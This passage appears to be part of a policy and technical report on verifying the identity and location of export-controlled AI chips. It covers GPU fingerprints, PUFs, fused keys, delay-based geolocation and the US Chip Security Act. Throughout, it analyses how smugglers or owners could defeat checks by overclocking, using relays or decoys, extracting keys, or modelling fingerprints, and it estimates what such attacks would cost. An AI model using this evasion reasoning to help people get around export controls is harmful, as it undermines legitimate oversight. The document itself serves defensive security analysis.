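The H200 experiment shows that individual GPUs of a current data-centre model differ measurably, and that ordinary software can detect the differences in seconds. It is much weaker evidence of how rare each fingerprint is, because 24 GPUs form only 276 pairs. If one pair in a million were too similar to tell apart, an experiment of this size would have about a 0.03% chance of including such a pair. At the same rate, each GPU in a fleet of five million would be indistinguishable from about five others.

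Even a much higher rate could go unnoticed, because finding no lookalikes among 276 pairs rules out only rates above roughly 1%. The bit-by-bit calculation used earlier for false matches can't provide an estimate instead, because the numbers in a race depend on one another and nobody has measured how much independent information they contain. A test of about 2,450 GPUs, which one large data centre could supply, would provide three million pairs, enough to rule out a rate of one in a million if it found no lookalikes.

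Results with more devices show how accuracy can fall, although the hardware and conditions differed.

| Test | Devices | Random guessing | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laor and colleagues, GTX 1650 machines | 10 | 10% | 95.8% |
| Tee and Happel, one run | 24 | 4.2% | 98.8% |
| Hohentanner and colleagues | 500 | 0.2% | 70% |
| Laor and colleagues, volunteers' computers | about 2,000 | 0.05% | 9.2% |

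The last result came from a web browser on computers in everyday use, after ten recording sessions per device. A verifier with direct access to an otherwise idle GPU should do better.

A registry also has an easier task than picking one GPU out of millions, because each GPU can first report its serial number. But the server needs a threshold for accepting a match, and the accuracy figures for the H200s come from a test without one. The classifier always chose the closest of 24 recorded GPUs, so it would also have matched an unrecorded decoy to one of them. If the threshold let one wrong GPU in 10,000 pass, an owner with 10,000 spares could expect to find a decoy for a given seed. Requiring matches on several seeds would make this much harder.

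Each check uses up a seed, so more checks require a longer enrolment. Weekly checks for five years would take 260 seeds. With eight recorded runs per seed and 2.9 seconds per run, enrolling each GPU would take about an hour and 40 minutes. The resulting database would also have to stay secret.

For GPUs already sold, enrolment would have to happen on the owner's premises. A dishonest owner could present a different GPU, so the verifier would need an inspector on site or some other proof of the GPU's identity. The GPU's fused key could provide this proof if nobody had extracted it before enrolment. The fingerprint would then protect against later theft of the key.

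Tee and Happel do not know how stable the fingerprints are. They list transport, power cycling, temperature and ageing as conditions still to test. Recording each GPU under several conditions might help, but would lengthen enrolment further. The restart results for DrawnApart are a reason to test power cycling first. If a routine restart changed the fingerprints of even 1% of GPUs, restarting a fleet of five million would produce 50,000 false alarms.

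### How far a GPU could move in the time saved

In a location check, the response time is the sum of the signal's travel time and the time the GPU takes to calculate the fingerprint. If the owner can shorten the calculation, the signal can travel farther without arriving late. Light covers about 200 kilometres of optical fibre per millisecond, so a run that normally takes *T* milliseconds and finishes a fraction *s* sooner allows an extra distance each way of

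*d* = 200 × *sT*/2 kilometres.

The division by two accounts for the return journey. For a run of 2.9 seconds, a 1% speed-up frees 29 milliseconds, enough for 2,900 kilometres each way. Singapore and Hong Kong are about 2,600 kilometres apart in a straight line.

| Speed-up | Time freed | Extra fibre each way |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.9 milliseconds | 290 km |
| 1% | 29 milliseconds | 2,900 km |
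| 7% | 203 milliseconds | 20,300 km |

A 7% speed-up would let the GPU be almost anywhere on Earth. To limit the hidden distance to 100 kilometres, the server's figure for the fastest possible run time would have to be accurate to within one millisecond, or about one part in 2,900.

Tee and Happel acknowledge that an owner might optimize the function or overclock the GPU (run it above its normal clock speed). It may be easier to shorten the warm-up by keeping the GPU warm. Overclocking might also change the outcome of the races and expose the owner, but this needs testing. Ordinary variation in run time causes the same difficulty even without these methods, because the server must allow for the slowest honest run, while a dishonest owner can use the fastest.

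A shorter fingerprint would help. If it took 150 milliseconds, like the DrawnApart prototype, a 1% speed-up would hide only 150 kilometres. No one has shown that such a short fingerprint can identify H200s reliably, and the occasional noisy runs on H200s suggest that accuracy might suffer. Taking the better of two runs makes the timing problem worse if the server times both together, so it should time each run separately.

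The server can't avoid the problem by measuring distance with a quick signed message and requesting the fingerprint separately. An owner who had extracted the key could have a nearby computer sign the quick message while the real GPU answered the slower request from abroad.

### Simulating the race, and the case for many functions

Even perfect timing would fail if a nearby computer could calculate the right fingerprint. Tee and Happel leave open whether this is possible and call for repeated attempts to break the method. The arbiter PUF is a reason for caution, because its responses to an enormous number of challenges depended on a small number of delays. A race between multiprocessors may also depend largely on a limited set of delays. The L40 measurements show that ordinary software can record the delay from each multiprocessor to the cache with very little noise. If such delays largely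 determine who wins each race, an owner could measure them before moving the GPU and use them to build a model.

The model might not have to simulate a complete GPU. A second H200 could run the function at full speed while software adjusted its results for the known differences between the two chips. This could still be difficult, since small timing effects may build up over many rounds in ways a simple model would miss. Nobody outside Nvidia has a full description of the hardware, but the owner has the GPU itself and can run the function on any number of seeds.

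Tee and Happel propose developing many fingerprinting functions. They argue that an owner is unlikely to defeat all of them, and that the possibility of an unfamiliar function in the next check would deter cheating. An unfamiliar function would be hard to defeat because the owner would have only seconds to answer, which is too little time to study new code. The owner would have to prepare in advance a model of the GPU that was general enough for any function.

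However, the server can check an answer only if it has already recorded that GPU's answer for the same function and seed. The manufacturer can record these answers secretly before sale, but this makes enrolment longer. A function invented later would require another trusted enrolment, on hardware the owner already has. Once the server has used a function, the owner has its code and can study it before the next check.

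The functions must also depend on different physical properties. Ten versions of the counter race might all reflect the same delays, and one good model could then defeat them all. A general speed-up such as overclocking could affect every function at once.

### Other hardware that software can measure

Li and Merchant's survey of 37 software PUFs suggests possible sources of a more varied set of functions. Several of these PUFs use dynamic random-access memory (DRAM), the main memory of most computers, which stores each bit as an electric charge that leaks away unless the device refreshes it. Cells lose charge at different rates, and some fail sooner than others when the device reads them too quickly.

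| Source of the fingerprint | Response time | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| SRAM at start-up | milliseconds to seconds | usually needs a restart |
| SRAM errors at low voltage | about 125 milliseconds | needs control of the voltage |
| DRAM cells losing their charge | 1 to 6 minutes | too slow for frequent checks |
| DRAM errors from reading too quickly | 3 to 90 milliseconds | needs fine control of memory timing |
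| Calculation errors in a processor | microseconds | needs safe control of voltage or clock speed |

A DRAM leakage test that takes minutes to respond would be unsuitable for measuring distance, because speeding it up by a tiny fraction would save enough time for a signal to reach any country. Reading DRAM too quickly gives a much faster response. But an AI accelerator's main memory is made of separate chips packaged with the processor, so this method would identify the memory and only indirectly the processor.

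G-PUF, one design in the survey, identifies a GPU by calculation errors in the processor itself. It overclocks the GPU until it makes mistakes in matrix multiplication, the main operation in AI computing. Responses differed by 55.6% between devices and 9.9% between readings of one device. The fast response would suit a location check, but a data-centre operator may be reluctant to let an outside party push expensive GPUs until they make errors. Li and Merchant found that nobody had yet demonstrated a PUF based on processor errors on an unmodified commercial processor.

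The survey also found that few studies measure how much entropy remains after error correction, or how much the helper data reveals. Its most serious warning for export control is that someone who controls the operating system, driver or firmware may be able to query a software PUF repeatedly, replay old responses, or change the voltage and timing that the responses depend on. A GPU's owner already controls the operating system and usually the driver.

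Nvidia could reduce the owner's control over the measurement by running it in its signed firmware and having the GPU sign the result. The signature would depend on the GPU's fused key, so an owner who extracted the key could sign a false fingerprint. But they would still have to predict the right fingerprint for each new seed, which the key alone would not let them do.

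## PUFs against stored keys for export-controlled AI chips

A verifier could use a fused key, a PUF or a software fingerprint to identify the accelerator it is communicating with. The choice depends on who might want to deceive the verifier and what they can do to the chip.

### The owner as the adversary

An export-controlled accelerator has to resist attacks by its owner, whereas payment cards and phones have to resist thieves, who usually have the device for a short time and whose victims will report the loss. The accelerator's owner keeps the chip for as long as it works, controls its power, cooling, network connection and operating system, and can ruin several chips while learning how to attack the rest.

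The owner profits if the chip works in a forbidden country while another device at the registered address passes identity checks in its place. This attack has to extract the chip's secret without breaking the processor. The owner could more easily make the chip unidentifiable and blame a fault.

*Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. In the article, an interview, Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) explains that a chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and that each sale is an opportunity for smuggling.

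These adversaries range in skill from a reseller with forged paperwork to a state laboratory. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, want protection against physical attacks by well-resourced actors, potentially including states. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), focuses more on less capable adversaries. It argues that location checks and a central chip registry would probably make large-scale cheating impractical for most adversaries other than states. If so, the choice between a fuse and a PUF matters mainly against an owner who can hire a laboratory, because an ordinary smuggler can't extract the key from either.

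### Measuring distance with a signed reply

A delay-based location check relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light. A landmark, meaning a trusted server at a known place, sends the chip a random number and times the reply. If the reply takes *T* milliseconds and the chip needs at least *p* milliseconds to produce it, the chip's distance is at most

*d* = 300 × (*T* − *p*)/2 kilometres.

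If a chip needs 2 milliseconds to produce a reply and the reply arrives after 6, the chip is within 600 kilometres of the landmark that sent the request. Several landmarks together narrow down the area. A late reply can make the chip seem farther away than it is, but nothing can make it seem nearer. GPS would be more precise, but IAPS notes that someone can fake its signals with about $200 of equipment.

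Estimates of the accuracy of location verification vary. IAPS gives a range of 10 to 1,000 kilometres, depending on the method. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* gives a median of about 60 miles (97 kilometres). Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites a CSET figure of about 20 miles (32 kilometres) at best.

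A verifier can get a tighter estimate than the physical limit gives by assuming that messages travel at the usual speed of internet traffic, which congestion and detours slow down. IAPS warns that an owner with dark fibre (private cable without other traffic) could beat that speed. If the verifier assumed 100 kilometres per millisecond and the owner achieved 200, the chip could be twice as far away as estimated.

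Timing shows only that something nearby answered. The chip identifies itself by signing the random number with its key, and the verifier checks the signature. Tee and Happel describe how this can fail if the owner moves the chip and leaves behind a decoy that has its key. Even a perfect measurement then locates only the decoy.

Signing takes time too. If that time varies by 10 milliseconds, the verifier has to allow for an extra 1,000 kilometres of fibre each way. A chip with a PUF should therefore rebuild its key before the verifier starts timing. This is difficult for an SRAM PUF, which gives its response only at power-up, because a server may run for months without a restart. The chip could keep the key in its registers between checks, but it would lose the advantage of a key that exists only briefly. Alternatively, the designer could give the PUF's memory its own power switch, so the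 chip can rebuild the key just before each check.

### What the Chip Security Act would require

The US Chip Security Act would require some form of verification for exported AI chips. It was not yet law on 5 December 2026, but Congress was close to adding it to the annual defence bill, which it has passed every year for more than half a century.

Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The original Senate version would have required location verification within 180 days, according to PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*. On 26 March 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version by voice vote. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) links the new urgency to an indictment the week before, in which prosecutors accused a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro of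 diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers. By July, senators planned to include the act and two other chip bills in their version of the defence bill, according to Office of Senator Banks' *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026).

On 3 December, Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to this plan. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes Scott as the last lawmaker whose approval the three bills needed. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) also reports the endorsement, citing Politico. Congressional leaders had not yet released the final text, which could differ from the committee's.

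Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the main passages of the committee's version of the Act. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips that leave the United States. The mechanism would have to enable "reliable verification of whether the product has been illegally diverted" to countries of concern. The department would choose among software, firmware, hardware, physical security and periodic audits at the customer's site. Rehman objects that the audits need not be surprise visits, so an owner could make the site look compliant beforehand.

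The same passage limits the requirement to techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day the Act becomes law. This wording favours keys that chips already have. A PUF that needs a new chip design would be hard to demand within a year, since designing, manufacturing and testing an accelerator takes longer than that. It would fit better into the second stage in the original Senate version, which asked for a study of further measures, including tamper prevention, and allowed the government to require them within two years of the study's completion.

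The bill does not require mechanisms that hinder a chip's function, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism", according to a clause quoted by the CAIS Action Fund, which supports the bill. A chip that failed to prove its identity could therefore keep working while officials investigated.

### Four sources of identity

The table compares the fused key in today's Nvidia GPUs with three alternatives. Entries in the column for PUF-derived keys refer to SRAM PUFs unless otherwise noted.

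| | Fused key | PUF-derived key | Fused key encrypted with a PUF key | Software fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy with the power off | readable in principle, but the known antifuse attack destroys the chip | no key to find; oxide-rupture bits may be readable | only encrypted data to find | no stored secret |
| Secrecy while running | key appears in registers | key appears in registers | both keys appear in registers | owner can measure the chip and may be able to model it |
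| Who else could hold the secret | factory, if it injected the key | factory, if it recorded the response | factory, if it injected the key | anyone with the registry's database |
| Failures over service life | probably fewest | depend on ageing, temperature and error correction | either part can fail | unknown, and restarts may cause some |
| Factory cost | fuses and a step to program them | PUF circuit, decoder, helper data and extra testing | all the costs of both | long enrolment of each GPU |
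| Chips already sold | works if they have a certified key | needs a new chip, or access to start-up memory | needs a new chip, or access to start-up memory | possible after a supervised enrolment |
| Repair and replacement | survives repairs that leave the fuses alone | manufacturer can restore lost helper data but not a drifted response | same limits as the PUF | new enrolment if the repair changes the timing |
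| What a foreign government can check | signatures and certificates | signatures and certificates | signatures and certificates | fingerprints it has enrolled itself |

Testing a PUF adds more to a chip's factory cost than the silicon does, since a few thousand memory cells and a decoder occupy very little of a large processor. A PUF may not reduce the number of fuses needed, because its helper data can take up more of them than the key would. The manufacturer also has to find out how the PUF behaves at high temperatures and as the chip ages, and may have to pay for a licence.

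Enrolling a software fingerprint takes an hour and 40 minutes per GPU, as calculated earlier, but would cost only about $5 per GPU if an hour on a GPU were worth $3. Enrolling a million GPUs would take about 1.7 million GPU-hours and cost about $5 million. The greater difficulty is the lack of evidence that the fingerprints last for five years.

Only the fused key can cover many chips already in use at once. FAI argues that Nvidia could add location checks to exported GPUs with a standard firmware update, and reports that a small team has demonstrated such a check on an H100. Nvidia's own tracking tool may cover fewer chips. Voltgrid News, citing Tech Times, reports that Nvidia supports the tool's attestation only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs. This limit presumably applies only to the tool, since the H100 can sign attestation reports in confidential mode.

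### Whether a PUF raises the cost of every chip

The usual argument for an SRAM PUF is that an unpowered chip contains no key. This is less of an advantage against a smuggler, because the known way to read an antifuse key destroys the processor, which the smuggler wants to keep. The smuggler therefore has to attack the chip while it is running, when either kind of key is exposed. The advantage would be greater if someone learned to read fuses without harming the chip.

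A PUF could still make the attack on a running chip more expensive. How much this helps depends on whether the owner pays the extra cost once or for every chip. The average cost per usable chip is roughly

*F*/*N* + (*v* + *qV*)/(1 − *q*)

where *F* is the cost of developing the attack, *N* the number of chips the owner wants to move, *v* the laboratory cost of each attempt, *q* the chance that an attempt ruins the chip, and *V* the price of a chip. The figures below are invented. They assume that a chip costs $30,000 and an attempt $2,000.

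| | 10 chips | 1,000 chips | 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development costs $5 million, and 10% of attempts ruin the chip | $506,000 | $10,600 | $6,100 |
| Development costs twice as much | $1,006,000 | $15,600 | $6,600 |
| Half of all attempts ruin the chip | $534,000 | $39,000 | $34,500 |

Doubling the development cost adds $500,000 per chip for an owner with ten chips, but only $500 per chip for an owner with 10,000. If the share of ruined chips rises to half, each identity costs more than a chip, however many identities the owner wants.

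An SRAM PUF probably has an effect similar to the one in the second row. The attacker must learn where and when the key appears, and can then reuse that knowledge on every chip of the same design. Each chip must still be attacked separately because it has its own key, but the same is true of fused keys. Nothing suggests that an SRAM PUF makes the chip more likely to break during the attack, since in the experiments described earlier its response did not change after nearly all the silicon behind it was removed.

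Physical protection that destroys the key or the chip during an intrusion would have an effect similar to the one in the third row. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEGs), in which a tamper-proof enclosure surrounds the AI chip and a second processor that checks how people use the chip. If someone tries to open the enclosure, a detection system wipes the signing key. It could also permanently disable the AI chip by blowing many of its fuses.

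O'Gara and colleagues suggest exploring PUFs for such enclosures as a way to avoid needing a battery. An ordinary detection system needs one to notice an intrusion while the device is unpowered, for example in a warehouse, whereas damage to a PUF enclosure destroys the key even when the power is off. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) also lists enclosure PUFs among its options. It notes that nobody has publicly broken the tamper-responsive devices from IBM and the company Private Machines, though it's unclear how well they would withstand state-backed attackers.

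These proposals use a PUF to detect an intrusion rather than to tell two chips apart. They make repair harder, because a technician who opens the enclosure to replace a faulty part destroys the device's identity just as a smuggler would. The manufacturer would need a supervised procedure for issuing a new identity.

### Whether only a PUF keeps the key from the factory

A PUF has a clear advantage over a key that a factory server injects, but a much smaller one over a key that the chip generates itself and writes to its fuses, as described earlier.

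The random number generator that produces a stored key has to work properly only once, but if it is faulty then, the chip has a weak key for life. An SRAM PUF depends on the quality of its memory cells, and its public helper data may reveal part of the secret. A manufacturer can test either one on sample chips. It would be hard to choose between them based on these risks alone.

With any of the three types of key, a designer could reduce the danger from factory copies by leaving some spare fuses on the chip. After delivery, the chip would generate a second random number in front of an inspector, store it in those fuses, and derive its identity from both secrets. A thief with only the factory's records would lack the second secret. The registry would have to record the new public key during the same visit, and anyone who could extract secrets from the running chip would still obtain both.

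### When a genuine chip loses its key

If 0.01% of PUFs failed permanently during a chip's service life, 100 genuine chips in a fleet of a million would look smuggled. The 0.01% rate is an assumption, because none of the ageing tests used an AI accelerator.

How misleading this is depends on the amount of smuggling. If smugglers had diverted 10,000 of the million chips, only about 1% of the silent chips would not have been smuggled. If they had diverted 100, that share would be half. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces US export controls, as having extremely constrained resources. Even so, inspecting 100 chips over several years would be a small task given a trade in hundreds of thousands of chips.

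An investigator can also count failures per owner. An owner with 10,000 chips should expect one failure. If failures are independent, only about one honest owner in 270 would have five or more. Five silent chips would therefore justify a visit, but an owner could hide perhaps three without attracting attention. If 100 owners of this size did so, 300 chips out of a million would go missing.

However, it is optimistic to assume that failures are independent. Chips from one production batch may share a weakness, and chips in one hall share a cooling system. The same 100 failures could all come from a batch of 2,000 chips with a failure rate of 5%, and a company that had bought the whole batch would look like a smuggler. A manufacturer should therefore publish how the failure rate varies between batches and temperatures, as well as the average.

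Ordinary breakdowns could easily outnumber lost keys. If 1% of accelerators broke down each year for other reasons, a fleet of a million would lose about 49,000 in five years. The registry needs a way to handle broken chips whether they use PUFs or stored keys, such as asking owners to return the intact package before it writes off a chip. A chip that has lost only its key is harder to handle, because it still works and its owner will want to keep it. An inspector would have to confirm its identity from markings or records before the manufacturer issued a new certificate.

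A spare key stored in fuses can serve as a backup to the PUF, but the verifier should accept it only after an inspection. If the verifier accepts either key automatically, an attacker needs to obtain only the easier one, and the PUF no longer adds any security.

### Relays, certificates and packages

Deriving the key from a PUF does not prevent a relay, in which the owner moves the genuine chip and leaves an ordinary computer at the registered address to pass each random number to the chip and each signature back. Only the added delay can reveal the relay. A relay to another continent adds an easily detectable delay, but a relay across a nearby border may not. If a landmark can place a chip only within 600 kilometres, and part of that circle lies in a forbidden country, a PUF does not help determine which country the chip is in.

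A PUF also does not protect the manufacturer's key for signing certificates. An attacker with that key could certify a false key pair under the serial number of a chip that had moved. A registry can limit the damage by recording every chip's public key at sale and refusing to replace it without an inspection. Someone who later stole the signing key could then not use it to substitute false keys for chips already registered. This precaution works equally well for fused keys and PUFs, and probably matters more than the choice between them.

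A modern accelerator can contain several dies (separate pieces of silicon), and a signature identifies only the die that holds the key. Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs, for instance, join two large dies in one package, along with stacks of memory. If the key were on a small companion die, an owner who managed to separate the two could move the computing die without the key. Taking apart an advanced package without damage is very difficult, but swapping parts would be much easier if the key were in a separate chip on the same circuit board.

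The safest arrangement gives each computing die its own secret and has the dies check one another at every startup. But the package then fails if any die loses its secret. With eight dies and a failure rate of 0.01% each, about 800 packages in a million would fail, instead of the 100 expected with a single secret. The failure rate also multiplies with fused keys, though this matters less if each key is more reliable.

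### What another government could check for itself

A country that buys American accelerators may worry that the manufacturer, or a US agency with influence over it, could keep copies of the keys, forge statements about where chips are, or revoke the certificates of honest owners. A treaty partner would have the same concern.

With either a fused key or a PUF, the foreign government can check the signatures and keep its own copy of the list of public keys. It can also open some chips and compare them with the design, if it has been published. If 1% of the chips contained an altered circuit, examiners who opened 300 at random would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one, provided they could recognize the alteration. No examination of a finished chip can show whether somebody recorded its secret at the factory, so even with a PUF, the chip's owner has to trust the manufacturer's account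 of the enrolment.

Petrie and colleagues want the design of the guarantee processor and enclosure to be open source, and the supply chain to be secure and monitored to the satisfaction of all parties. This would take far more cooperation than changing how chips store their keys.

A software fingerprint has the advantage that the importing country could choose its own seeds, measure the GPUs on arrival and check them later without relying on any secret from the manufacturer. But the country would have to trust its own measurements and deal with the unsolved problems of stability and simulation described earlier.

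### Views on tracking and on identity

The public argument is mostly about whether governments should track chips and how well the timing works, and much less about how a chip proves its identity.

CSET's researchers compared physical inspections, inspections by mail and video, inventory software and several kinds of geolocation. They required a method to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, and found that only physical inspections and ping-based checks (CSET's term for delay-based ones) qualified. In more than 10 million simulated scenarios, inspections never detected more diverted chips per dollar than ping-based checks. Feldgoise still sees inspections as a useful supplement and acknowledges that ping-based checks have serious limitations. Ping-based checks are secure only if the key stays in the chip. If an owner can extract it, physical inspections have an advantage that the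 cost comparison may understate.

IAPS is similarly favourable. It estimates that a software-only system would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years, and it includes a cryptographic exchange with the chip in the method. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, a later IAPS report by Avellar, concentrates on methods that governments could introduce in about a year. A scheme that waited for new chips with PUFs would not have the low cost or the short timetable.

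Some earlier proposals emphasised hardware more. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2024) sketched a hardened security module for every high-performance data-centre chip. The module would support attestation and could block a chip that lacked up-to-date firmware or a valid licence. CNAS expected later generations to move towards full tamper-proofing, which would reduce the need for physical inspections. The proposal covers both identity and control and goes well beyond what the Chip Security Act would require.

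The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says that Nvidia's staff privately took the opposite view. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) quotes him recalling their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this", but notes that they put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes the methods as mature.

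Nvidia's conduct supports Foster's account. On 30 November 2026, the company announced that it would require cloud providers outside the United States that rent out GPUs to use Fleet Intelligence, its tool for verifying the identity and location of GPUs. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the tool is free. According to Voltgrid News, it already covers more than 100,000 GPUs, but Nvidia has not said when the requirement begins or what happens to a provider that refuses. Since the tool relies on attestation, Nvidia is in effect asking regulators to trust the keys in its GPUs. As described earlier, its white paper excludes sophisticated physical attacks from the threats those keys must withstand.

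Critics of tracking mostly raise objections that no form of chip identity could resolve. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that location features would give attackers a new way into the systems that use the chips. Any new firmware that communicates with outside servers carries this risk, but the risk depends much more on that firmware than on whether the key comes from a fuse or a PUF.

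Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that real-time tracking is not feasible at scale and that a chip's location means little without context. A GPU in Singapore might run cloud services for an American company or belong to a training cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China. Nvidia's requirement for cloud providers weakens the feasibility claim, at least for large data centres with cooperative operators. The point about context still holds, because the GPU would give the same valid signature from the same building in either case.
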